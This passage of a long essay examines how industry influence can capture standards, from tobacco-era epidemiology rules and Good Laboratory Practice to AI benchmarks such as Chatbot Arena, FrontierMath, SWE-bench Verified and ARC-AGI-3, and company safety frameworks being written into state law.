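Sanders worried that a respected code would backfire, because once everybody accepted it, the company would find it harder to dismiss an unwelcome study that had followed it. This is a good reason not to treat every company-sponsored rule as captured. Much of what these codes demand, such as clear plans and complete records, improves research and limits what the sponsor can say later. Philip Morris needed the threshold for its purpose, but Sanders expected epidemiologists to refuse it.

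The campaign failed to get its rule in Europe. Ong and Glantz found no European Union resolution on good epidemiological practices by late 2000, and the contributors to Bero's chapter knew of none afterwards. The industry had more success with American legislation. A 1998 law gave the public access to data from federally funded research, and the Data Quality Act followed two years later. Access to data usually helps science, and outsiders can use it to find real mistakes. But the laws covered only government-funded studies, so companies could reanalyse their critics' data while keeping their own private.

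Tobacco companies were even more successful in technical committees. Their research organisation, CORESTA, gathered evidence for the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and suggested the standards that ISO adopted for measuring tar and nicotine. Bero writes that these standards wrongly imply a health benefit from low-tar cigarettes. A smoking machine takes the same puffs from every cigarette, but a person can draw harder on a weak one. A laboratory can therefore follow the method exactly and publish a low figure that has little to do with what smokers inhale. The industry also supplied data to the American society that sets ventilation standards. The society adopted a standard for comfort that ignored the health effects of second-hand smoke.

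Committees may be easier to influence than parliaments, though two cases can't establish that. One plausible reason is that a committee's decisions can look like technical details. How a smoking machine should puff seemed a matter for engineers, and few people outside the industry had the data or the patience to argue about it. By contrast, a demand to disregard relative risks below 2 obviously excludes evidence, and epidemiologists could see how it would affect their own work.

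### Good records as a filter

A rule can also become harmful when officials use it for a purpose it was not designed for. Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) is a set of requirements for how laboratories plan, record and archive their studies. US regulators introduced it in the late 1970s to restrain companies and their contractors, after inspectors had found fraudulent and careless work at laboratories that tested products for industry.

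Thirty years later, scientists were arguing over GLP's role in the assessment of bisphenol A, the plastics chemical from the dispute about insensitive rats. In *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices as a Criterion for Selecting Data* (2009), John Peterson Myers and colleagues criticised US and European regulators for giving two industry-funded studies that complied with GLP much more weight than the many publicly funded studies that did not. They argued that complying with GLP does not make a study valid, and that validity requires sensitive methods, suitable controls and replication by independent laboratories.

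Defenders of the regulators' approach, including the toxicologist Rochelle Tyl, considered studies that follow official guidelines better suited to setting safe doses. These studies tend to use more animals, test several doses, and give the chemical by mouth, which is how most people take it in. Many academic studies are small and explore how a chemical acts in the body, without trying to establish a safe level. Under GLP, regulators can also inspect the raw records. A regulator who ignored these advantages would sometimes base a decision on a chance result from a few mice.

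The defence makes a convincing case for large, well-documented studies, but a weaker one for using GLP to decide which studies to take seriously. Complete records cannot make up for an unsuitable animal, such as a rat that barely responds to oestrogen. Sanders wrote in his memo that if two laboratories follow GLP and measure arsenic, their answers will agree at least 95% of the time. But two laboratories that use the same insensitive rats will also agree, and both can miss the same harm.

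Complying with GLP is also expensive. Commercial laboratories build compliance into their business, while universities rarely have another reason to comply. A filter based on GLP can therefore sort studies by who paid for them, even though funding is not one of its criteria. In vom Saal and Hughes's comparison, 94 of the 106 studies that avoided the insensitive rats, or 89%, found effects. If a filter let through only the eight industry-funded studies of the 106, that share would fall to zero without any researcher changing a result.

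It is harder to say whether this was capture than in the tobacco case, because regulators created GLP and had an honest reason to trust it. If industry was defending a convenient use of an existing rule, the standard would be captured only if that defence helped to keep the filter in place at the public's expense. Regulators could, with little loss, have demanded good records and checked separately whether the animals were able to show the effect. AI testers face the same choice when they judge each other's work by how completely it reports the settings. Full reporting allows a second tester to repeat an evaluation of Heron, the imaginary AI model, but it does not show whether the prompts were good enough to bring out what Heron can do.

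### How funding can change a field without changing anyone's mind

In all these disputes, somebody argued for or defended a particular rule, but Holman and Bruner describe how research can be biased without anyone doing so. In *Experimentation by industrial selection*, they use a formal model and the history of medicine to argue that industry funding can bias a whole research community without corrupting any individual in it.

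Researchers honestly prefer different methods, and some methods are more likely than others to produce the results a company would like. The company funds the researchers who already use those methods and doesn't ask anyone to change. With more money, these researchers complete more studies, publish more and train more students, who tend to learn their teachers' methods. Over time, those methods become more common in the field. This resembles natural selection, in which a population changes because some members leave more descendants, even though the individual members don't change.

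Holman and Bruner name two conditions for this. Researchers must use different methods, since a company cannot select among researchers who all work in the same way. The field must also reward merit. Hiring committees usually judge merit partly by how much good work someone has produced, and funding increases that amount. A committee can therefore pass on a sponsor's preference by hiring the most productive applicant, even if it has never heard of the sponsor and would be horrified to favour it.

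A calculation much simpler than their model shows how quickly the shift can happen. Suppose half of all testers give Heron one attempt at each dangerous task and report about 10%, while the other half allow ten attempts and report about 65%. In each round of funding, the one-attempt group's output grows by half relative to the other group's. After five rounds it is about 7.6 times as large (1.5⁵), so the one-attempt group produces about 88% of the field's output (7.6/8.6).

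| Round | One-attempt share of published tests | Average published result for Heron |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 60% | 32% |
| 2 | 69% | 27% |
| 3 | 77% | 23% |
| 4 | 84% | 19% |
| 5 | 88% | 16% |

Heron's capabilities have not changed, and every tester has used the same method throughout, yet the average published result has fallen by more than half. A reader who followed the literature would probably conclude that early testers had exaggerated the danger and that the field had since corrected itself.

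A majority of this kind can then become a convention. Suppose a newcomer with no sponsor reads three evaluations picked at random and copies the method that most of them use, as a careful beginner should. If 88% of evaluations use one attempt, she will adopt one attempt about 96% of the time. Once most newcomers enter the field this way, the methods of funded and unfunded testers will look alike, even though funding created the majority.

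The result depends heavily on the size of the advantage. With an advantage of 10% a round instead of 50%, the one-attempt group would need about 21 rounds to reach 88%. The starting share also matters. If only a tenth of the field used the method at first, a 50% advantage would bring it to 46% after five rounds and to a majority after six. A company can therefore make an unpopular method very influential, but it needs time or a lot of money.

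Stopping the funding would not undo the change. If both groups grew at the same rate from the sixth round on, the share would stay at 88%. To restore an even split, another funder would have to give the ten-attempt group the same advantage for five rounds. Supporting several methods from the start is cheaper for a public funder because it prevents the gap. Telling researchers to disclose their funding does less, since the problem is how many honest studies of each kind exist.

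There is some evidence of funders steering a field in this way. In 1988 three tobacco companies founded the Center for Indoor Air Research. Between 1989 and 1993 it awarded $11.2 million to projects reviewed by a scientific advisory board, and 70% of those projects examined indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. The Center's board of tobacco executives separately approved $4.0 million for other projects, almost two-thirds of which concerned second-hand smoke. Bero suggests that the companies funded the reviewed projects to gain credibility and draw attention away from tobacco. Many of the scientists may have been studying pollution because it interested them. The Center influenced the choice of topics more than methods, but the mechanism is similar, because its money determined which kinds of honest research there would be more of.

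### The heart-rhythm drugs again

In the 1980s, companies that made heart drugs could make use of a real disagreement about method. In large studies, researchers had linked 25% to 50% of sudden cardiac deaths to irregular heart rhythms. But experts who accepted the link could still doubt that doctors should treat everyone who had extra heartbeats. Bernard Lown, one of the theory's best-known proponents, wrote in 1979 that only a minority of patients needed their extra heartbeats suppressed.

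The companies used their money to promote the more convenient view. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* recounts from Holman's work that they increased their funding for researchers who promoted suppression, such as Joel Morganroth, who led the expert panel, and apparently declined to fund critical research. They hired sympathetic cardiologists to teach seminars to doctors who might later prescribe the drugs, gave doctors copies of favourable studies, and let some of them try out the drugs before they came to market. A cardiologist who had always believed in suppression could accept this support without saying anything he thought was false.

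This history involved deliberate rewriting as well as selection. Morganroth limited criticism at the conference that set the standard for approval. Companies also made the evidence look larger than it was by publishing the same study several times in different journals, and in some cases they hindered the publication of contrary results. Holman and Bruner's argument implies that the field could have moved in the same direction even if everyone had behaved well, so a historian who looks only for misconduct might miss part of the cause.

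The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which used a different measure of success, eventually settled the question. It began in 1987 and randomly assigned 1,455 patients at 27 centres to one of two drugs, encainide or flecainide, or to a placebo. The investigators stopped this part of the trial in April 1989, after following patients for an average of ten months. By then 33 of the 730 patients on the drugs (4.5%) had died of an irregular rhythm or suffered a non-fatal cardiac arrest, compared with 9 of the 725 on placebo (1.2%). Counting deaths from all causes, about one additional patient died for every 22 who took the drugs. A third drug, moricizine, soon turned out badly too.

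More trials that counted extra heartbeats would only have added to the evidence for the drugs. The investigators discovered the harm because they counted deaths instead, and because people on both sides of the argument agree on what a death means.

### Where AI testing differs

The selection calculation leaves out most of what researchers do, including reading criticism, comparing methods and abandoning bad ideas. The publicly funded toxicologists, for example, stopped using the insensitive rats. The growth rate of 50% is also invented. To apply the argument to AI, researchers would have to measure how much more work company-supported testers produce than others, and whether their students and readers copy their methods.

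Even then, a method's spread would not prove capture, because companies also have reasons to fund good methods. Suppose a developer funds testers who write difficult new questions because the old ones no longer distinguish between its models. Those testers will publish more and attract imitators, and the field will improve. Telling this apart from capture still requires comparing the new method with the old one.

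The tobacco record is also exceptional. Historians can read the industry's plans because lawsuits and a 1998 settlement forced companies to release millions of internal documents, and Bero points out that the public has no such insight into most industries. Even the tobacco record has gaps. Hirschhorn and Bialous could only search papers that companies had produced for particular court cases, and British American Tobacco blacked out parts of the documents that, judging by their titles, detailed its "structured risk assessment". AI companies have released few internal papers about how they chose their test conditions, so the absence of an incriminating memo is only weak evidence that they acted well. The tobacco memos are not evidence of wrongdoing by AI companies.

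Methods also change much faster in AI testing than in medicine. In medicine, a round of selection may last as long as it takes to train a new generation of researchers. AI testers can replace a benchmark within a year or two, which gives funding less time to build a majority for any one method. Suppose that after each round a fifth of the field moves to new methods, half of which suit the company. With the same 50% advantage, methods that suit the company would settle at about 76% of the field and never reach 88%. If half the field moved each round, they would settle at about 59%. Turnover therefore weakens selection considerably but doesn't cancel it. It also gives little protection if testers replace the questions but keep the old testing rules, such as allowing only one attempt at each question in a new virology set.

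The biggest difference is that AI testers often have no measure comparable to a count of deaths. For a coding test, they can at least check whether models with high scores help programmers finish real work. But the most important safety tests concern rare disasters, and a company that sees a bad result is supposed to add safeguards. If no disaster follows, the test may have been right, the safeguards may have worked, or nobody may have tried to misuse the model. Ten years without a disaster can follow either a lenient test or a strict one, so supporters of either can claim that events have proved them right.

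AI testers can compare standards more easily than the cardiologists could. Comparing two standards for approving a heart drug took about two years and a trial with more than a thousand patients. Testers can run the same model under a rule that allows one attempt and a rule that allows ten, often within days and without endangering anyone. The results can show how much of the model's ability a rule misses, but not how often a test predicts a real catastrophe. The testers need access to the model and enough computing time, and for the most capable models they usually have to get both from the developer.

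## Who chooses the benchmarks and the test conditions

Testers tend to reuse existing benchmarks and settings, so the people who first chose them influence many later results, though they perhaps made those choices years earlier and for another purpose. Companies can also influence the choices at several points, from the first list of tasks to when testers stop using the benchmark.

### From the first question to retirement

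A benchmark's questions favour some skills over others, even when they come from the public rather than a designer. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website where people type in a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its leaderboard ranks the models by these votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a published sample of 33,000 Arena conversations contains dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mention Chaucer. The site also limited prompts to 12,000 characters, so its rankings revealed little about how well models handle long documents.

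The designers must then combine the results into a score. Even a plain average over all questions gives a subject twice the weight if it has twice as many questions. Changing the scoring rule can also rearrange a leaderboard. In 2026 Arena changed how it scores a model's use of the command line, the text window through which programmers control a computer. A session without failures now counts in the model's favour, and many models moved as a result, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

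Test conditions can favour whoever has the most money. If a benchmark has no spending limit, its scores partly reflect how much a company is willing to pay. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing power to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles.

Some companies also see a benchmark before others do. They can use early access to find ambiguous questions, which helps all users, but they can also use it to give their own models an advantage by training them on similar material. If the organisers allow private trial runs, a company can test several versions of a model and publish only the best result.

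Eventually someone decides a benchmark, or part of it, is no longer useful, usually because the best models now answer nearly every question correctly. That reason can be checked when the score is a plain average over questions. Removing questions that two models both answer correctly cannot change which model scores higher, so if removing the "solved" questions reverses their order, the models must have differed on some of those questions.

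### A model of benchmark capture

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe the incentive to influence a benchmark with two equations. The first gives the weight ω of question j when company i tries to influence the design:

ωⱼ = ωⱼ⁰ + λℓᵢaᵢⱼ

Here ωⱼ⁰ is the weight the question would have without any influence, and ℓᵢ is the effort the company puts in. The term aᵢⱼ indicates whether the question suits the company's strengths, and λ is how easily the designers give way. If λ is zero, no amount of effort changes the weights. The second equation gives the company's payoff:

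Πᵢ = R(sᵢ) − C − κ(ℓᵢ)

R(sᵢ) is what the company gains from its score sᵢ, for instance in sales or reputation. C is the cost of improving the model, whether in general or only for this benchmark, and κ(ℓᵢ) is the cost of the influence. A profit-seeking company will keep adding influence until a little more would cost more than it brings in. Proposition 5 of the paper states that companies have an incentive to steer benchmarks towards their own strengths, and that this incentive grows as more depends on the scores and as the designers become easier to influence.

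Suppose a benchmark covers coding and medicine.

| | Coding | Medicine | Equal weights | 0.7 coding, 0.3 medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 50 | 70 | 78 |
| Model B | 60 | 85 | 72.5 | 67.5 |

Model B wins under equal weights and Model A wins under the others, although neither model's answers have changed. Model A's developer doesn't need to give coding a weight of 0.7, because Model A takes the lead at about 0.54.

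Esposito and Zhang expect companies to influence a benchmark's choice of questions more often than its numerical weights. If the benchmark has 50 questions on each subject and uses a plain average, removing eight typical medical questions puts Model A ahead, 71.7 to 71.4. Few readers would be suspicious of a benchmark with 50 coding questions and 42 medical ones.

Neither set of weights is inherently correct. If the benchmark is for companies that mostly write software, a weight of 0.7 may reflect their needs better than 0.5. The equations don't measure how well the weights fit the benchmark's purpose, so they cannot show capture on their own.

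They also have an important gap. In the paper, a model's score is its true quality plus a systematic bias plus random noise, and the question weights affect only the noise. Putting more weight on any question that still separates the models makes the benchmark more precise. Taken literally, this means that a company that lobbied for its favourite questions would improve the benchmark for everyone and gain nothing on average. Proposition 5 makes sense only if a company's score rises when favourable questions count for more. The proof assumes this, and scoring models by a weighted average like the one in the table would make it true.

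The model also considers only one company at a time. If Model B's developer pushes as hard for medicine as Model A's developer pushes for coding, the weights may stay where they were. Rivalry gives much less protection when the companies want the same thing. On a test for dangerous abilities, the reward R falls as the score rises, so several developers whose models are close to a risk threshold would all gain from a less sensitive test, and few of their rivals would have a reason to object.

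Benchmark scores can also drift away from what users need without any lobbying. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with six AI developers, 51 groups of customers and 13 benchmarks. The benchmarks put more weight on reasoning and coding than the customers did. The developers learned which skills raised their scores and invested in those. The scores then overstated how much customers benefited, although no developer had tried to change a benchmark. Keeping the questions and their weights private narrowed the gap on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. The researchers assumed the mismatch in weights, so the simulation cannot show how large it is in reality.

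*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) draws on political philosophy to make a related argument that benchmarking can harm smaller laboratories and some groups of users through ordinary practices, each of which the people involved could defend. Such harm is hard to classify as capture because it may not trace back to any company's influence.

### Private trials on Chatbot Arena

Singh and colleagues combined records of two million Arena votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also sampled the site's traffic from January to March 2025 to look for unreleased models running under false names. They found 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for models that interpret images. No academic laboratory had any. Companies did not have to publish the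 scores of versions they chose not to release.

This helps a company because scores come from a sample of votes, so even identical models will get slightly different ones. If a company submits many versions and releases the one with the best score, it is partly selecting for luck. The researchers tested this by submitting two identical copies of a model from Cohere, the AI company where most of them worked. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 17 points means winning about 52% of the time, and a lead of 38 points about 55%.

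Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain from testing many versions, but they report it inconsistently. Their summary of findings gives about 100 points for 10 versions, while their description of the simulation gives about 50 points for 20. Arena replied that the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions varied. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note supporting that reply, adds that the simulation did not use Arena's actual scoring method. Singh and colleagues describe scoring simulated votes with that method, so the two sides may have been discussing different drafts.

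Separating luck from real differences between versions resolves much of the disagreement. The identical copies had margins of error of about 21 points. If these are ordinary 95% margins, the best of 27 identical copies would score a little over 20 points too high on average. Four times as many votes would halve that figure. Arena is therefore probably right that luck alone produces a modest gain and that fresh votes remove it. Because the margins overlap, the 17-point difference between the copies is ordinary noise, as Arena says. But a company that releases its luckiest version benefits from this noise until the fresh votes arrive.

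Real differences between versions do not shrink with more votes. Arena considers this an advantage, because a good benchmark should help a company find its best model. This defence is fair if Arena's voters want what other users want. But a company that tries 27 versions will find the one that best suits Arena's voters, which may not be the best for other uses.

In another experiment, Singh and colleagues trained otherwise identical models with different amounts of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. The model trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons against a fixed opponent, while the model whose training material was 70% Arena data won 49.9%. The second model scored slightly lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 65.9% compared to 66.5%.

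Arena objected that ArenaHard uses a language model as the judge instead of human votes. The researchers relied on a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Arena's human rankings, but a correlation across existing models may not hold for a model trained to do well on this kind of prompt. The experiment shows that a model can improve at Arena-style questions without improving in general, but it doesn't show how much the model's Arena rank would rise.

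Meta's public entry added a different problem, because it was a version of Llama 4 customised to appeal to human voters. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), Arena wrote that Meta should have made this clearer and that Arena was updating its policies. Branford and Kraft quote Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, as saying that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. This looks more like gaming than capture, since Arena regarded the entry as a departure from its rule and then tightened the rule.

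Singh and colleagues had an interest of their own, which they disclosed, because Cohere competes with Meta and Google. Arena disputed that it gave large companies special treatment. It replied that any provider could test unreleased models and that its policy had been public since March 2024. It also said it had helped Cohere test nine such models in 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Still, a company that can afford to build 27 versions of a model benefits more from being allowed to submit them.

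The two sides are closer on another disputed figure. Arena complained that the paper put open models at only 8.8% of the leaderboard, when the official figure was 40.9%. But the paper splits open models into two groups. Fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data and models with downloadable weights received 29.7%, for a total of 38.6%.

Arena's decisions about which models to keep comparing also affected the ranking. It had officially listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons. Arena had effectively retired 80% of the proprietary models and nearly 90% of the open ones. A retired model's score can become outdated because users' questions change. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5%. A retired model that was unusually good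 at Russian would have kept a score earned when a larger share of prompts were in English.

The researchers recommended five changes. By April 2026, the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* had clearly adopted one of them.

| Recommendation | Arena's rule in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Arena shares private results only with the provider, which may withdraw a version |
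| Set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time | Providers may test several versions, within the system's capacity |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | Arena sets no such shares |
| Choose comparisons that most reduce uncertainty | Arena usually samples public models evenly, with more comparisons for new and leading ones |
| List all retired models | Arena keeps a public list |

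Arena now also marks a score as preliminary if it comes from votes on an unreleased model, until enough people have voted on the released one. This deals well with luck but does nothing about unpublished scores, which Willison considered the most interesting point in the paper. He argued that withholding them encourages companies to game the leaderboard and hides how well they are doing at building useful models.

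Arena's rule on private trials meets two of the three conditions for capture. First, companies that can afford to submit many versions get results biased in their favour, even if they follow the rule honestly. Second, readers learn less than they could. Arena could keep a company's trials secret until release and then publish all the scores. Some companies might then submit fewer versions, but Arena would lose little else.

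It is harder to establish the remaining condition, that a commercial interest shaped the rule or keeps it in place. Singh and colleagues suspect that concessions to large providers accumulated over time, but they present no record of a company asking for this rule. Arena published its policy in March 2024, and it incorporated only in April 2025, according to The Next Web (2026). Customer payments therefore cannot explain where the rule came from, though they could help to explain why it survives. OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft are among the companies that pay Arena to evaluate their models, according to Roof and Drew's *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*. The research firm Sacra estimates in *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* that Arena's annualised revenue reached $100 million in June 2026. It is reasonable to suspect capture here, and evidence that paying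 customers had opposed the missing reforms would make the case much stronger.

### A mathematics benchmark and its owner

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI. Such problems are expensive because few people can write them. Esposito and Zhang argue that private funders pay too little for good benchmarks, since most of the benefit goes to others. Epoch approached several funders before it reached an agreement with OpenAI, which had an obvious use for the problems and could afford them.

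Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI can see all the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was setting aside as a holdout set for checking results independently. Epoch may test any company's models on FrontierMath and publish the scores, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

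Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its model o3, whose FrontierMath score was part of the publicity. The public learned of the funding on 20 December, according to Feedbagel's *Epoch AI criticized for delayed disclosure of OpenAI funding for FrontierMath benchmark*. Epoch explained the ownership and access only after it was criticized.

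Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about OpenAI's involvement either. Most believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to a post described in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch acknowledges that its contract allowed it to tell them an AI company was the sponsor.

OpenAI made only a verbal promise not to train its models on the problems, according to an Epoch statement in the LessWrong forum discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately, but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the holdout set, according to The Decoder.

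A holdout set is a good safeguard, but one with only 50 problems can reveal only a large effect. If a model solves about 25% of the problems, its scores on the 50 holdout problems and the other 250 could differ by up to about 13 percentage points through chance alone. A five-point gain from seeing the solutions would therefore probably go unnoticed. OpenAI also receives the text of the holdout problems, so it could pay mathematicians to solve them. Nothing suggests that it did, but withholding only the solutions is weaker protection than keeping the problems secret too.

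Branford and Kraft argue that the arrangement undermined the conditions for trustworthy benchmarking. They have a point about trust, because readers in December 2024 could not judge a risk that nobody had fully described to them. But the score may still be correct, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems or steered Epoch towards the kinds of mathematics its models were good at.

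A commercial interest clearly shaped who could see FrontierMath. Outsiders also learned less from o3's score than they would have if no developer had held the solutions, although the benchmark might not have existed without OpenAI's money. There is no evidence, however, that honest use of the benchmark gives results that favour OpenAI. On the present evidence, this was a badly disclosed conflict of interest rather than capture of the benchmark.

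Epoch AI has promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly. Its page on an expansion of the FrontierMath benchmark, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, now states that OpenAI funded the work and has exclusive access to part of it. Readers can use such disclosures to discount a score, but they still have to guess by how much.

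### Safety scores that rise with capability

A company could also benefit from a safety benchmark that its models pass simply by becoming more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues tested how common such benchmarks are in *Safetywashing* (2024). They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading. They then combined each model's results into a single capability score, weighting the tests so that the scores varied as much as possible between models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results.

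They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and 0% means they are unrelated. If five models appear in the same order on both lists except that the top two are swapped, the correlation is 90%.

Two of the benchmarks measured how much people like a model's answers, which some researchers treat as a sign that the model is aligned with human wishes. MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that a language model grades, had a correlation of 78.7% with general ability, and Chatbot Arena had a correlation of 62.1%. The ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so scores on MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena were about as closely tied to general ability as scores on an ordinary ability test. The correlations with the computing power used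 in training were almost the same.

Ren and colleagues use the word "safetywashing" for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. They recommend reporting how strongly each new safety benchmark correlates with capability. This is useful advice, but a high correlation doesn't necessarily make a benchmark bad. More capable models may cause fewer accidents, as the researchers acknowledge, and an accurate safety test would reflect that. A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good either, since a list of random numbers would have a correlation close to zero.

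Ren and colleagues tested models that are now old on particular benchmarks, so their percentages may not apply to current models and benchmarks. The concern has lasted, however, and Eriksson and colleagues included safetywashing in their review of reasons to doubt benchmarks.

A safety score that rises with capability suits a company that sells ever more capable models, because each new model gets a better safety result without extra safety work. Testers could make the score more informative by also reporting how far it differs from the usual score for models of the same capability. If those models usually score 70 on a safety test and a new one scores 80, the ten-point difference would show readers what the developer may have achieved beyond general progress. But Arena began as an academic project, and Ren and colleagues do not claim that companies designed these benchmarks to make themselves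 look good. Unless there is some sign that a commercial interest created or protected them, these benchmarks are weak measures of safety rather than examples of capture.

Interviews with people who build safety benchmarks offer some evidence on why weak benchmarks might survive. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five of these people between November 2025 and January 2026. One, an industry worker with more than ten years of experience, thought corporations often develop and publicise safety benchmarks "as a part of PR campaign". Another worried that the benchmarks give developers a false sense of safety. Those in industry said their own companies based decisions on red-teaming, user logs and user feedback instead of published benchmarks.

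The study covered only five people, whom the researchers found through their own contacts and social media, so it cannot show how common this is. If it is common, companies have little reason to repair public benchmarks, because a company that relies on internal tests loses nothing when a public benchmark misleads. Customers and journalists, however, may have only the public benchmark to go by. This neglect could keep a bad standard in place almost as effectively as a campaign to defend it, but it would count as capture only if the companies also resisted attempts to replace the benchmark.

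### Giving up a benchmark and publishing two scores

Companies sometimes use their influence to expose a benchmark's faults. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix problems in real software, and developers have often advertised their scores on it. *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, an article in The Decoder, reported that OpenAI published an audit in February 2026 and declared that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. The auditors found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. They also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. That is at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or about 16%. OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro, another coding benchmark, the same year.

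A company might abandon a benchmark because its rivals have caught up, so OpenAI's decision to abandon SWE-bench Verified proves little about its motives. But anyone can check whether a particular test rejects a correct solution, and Epoch AI also rated the benchmark "Flawed" on its own page about it in September 2026. Even if the decision suited OpenAI, readers lost only a misleading score and learned why it was misleading, so the requirement of a loss is not met, at least for this benchmark. The risk of capture would return if OpenAI then chose the replacement for everyone else, since a company's endorsement can influence others as much as its criticism.

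The organisers of a benchmark can also limit a company's influence over test conditions by publishing results under more than one set. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which organises the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with a second harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the information in the model's context window.

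OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, which is true only of the higher score, 99.9%. ARC Prize treats the lower score, 62.7%, as the fair comparison with other companies' models because it comes from a harness that does not depend on the provider. Because ARC Prize published both, readers can separate the model's ability from the help it received from OpenAI's software without underestimating what the model and software can do together, which customers using both will want to know.

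OpenAI's features shaped one of the two test conditions, and that one produced the result OpenAI preferred. But the public lost no information, because ARC Prize published the other score on the same day and explained the difference. The case for capture would be much stronger if each company's own harness became the only standard. Each company would then report its model's score with the software that suits it best, and readers would not see a gap like Astra's 37 points.

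## How company risk thresholds become the common rule

Each AI developer mostly decides for itself which test results for dangerous abilities should trigger stronger safeguards, and writes those thresholds into its safety framework. California and New York now require the largest developers to publish such a framework and follow it, so one company's thresholds can end up shaping the legal expectations for its rivals.

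### From one company's policy to state law

The evaluator METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. In the policy's online version history, Anthropic (2026) describes its goal for the first year as offering an example that other companies might draw on. Sixteen companies promised frameworks of their own at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined them later.

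Some passages in these documents are very alike. Anthropic set a threshold at significant help with weapons for people with "basic technical backgrounds", while OpenAI set one at meaningful help for "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". The companies could have arrived at similar wording independently because both were worried about misuse by amateurs, but each could also read the other's policy.

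According to METR's *Common Elements*, all twelve frameworks describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy. Nine say when the company would halt a release, and only seven say that tests should bring out a model's full abilities. A lawmaker looking for industry consensus in this list would find agreement that companies may revise their policies, but not that they should test a model's full abilities.

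In Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), California's lawmakers noted that the major developers had already made such frameworks "an industry best practice". They required each framework to describe how its developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". A developer that accurately describes a weak approach meets that requirement. The clause lists industry consensus alongside formal standards, and while committees are still drafting those standards, the Frontier Model Forum's accounts of what its member companies agree on will probably fill much of the gap.

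New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish a framework and follow it, Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The article is a critical account from the Midas Project, which tracks companies' safety promises. The EU's code of practice goes a little further. In the passage METR quotes, signatories must define "measurable" risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. A developer must therefore add a tier if its model reaches the highest one, but the developer still decides where to set each tier.

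The same model is now moving towards federal law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same core in bills from Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts, and reports that these bills are inspiring a possible federal one. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a blueprint, published by OpenAI in June 2026, under which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. If Congress did so, practices that companies started would become binding nationwide, partly at a company's suggestion.

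Lawmakers had good reasons to start from what companies already did. Gallagher concedes that the developers understood their systems best and that no bill would have passed without building on their approach. She also cites the policy writer Dean Ball, who sees SB 53's lack of detailed requirements as a strength because the technology changes too fast for legislators to choose the right tests. Under the law, a developer that breaks its own framework, or makes a misleading statement about following it, now risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) objects that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's attorney general.

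### Changing the threshold instead of the result

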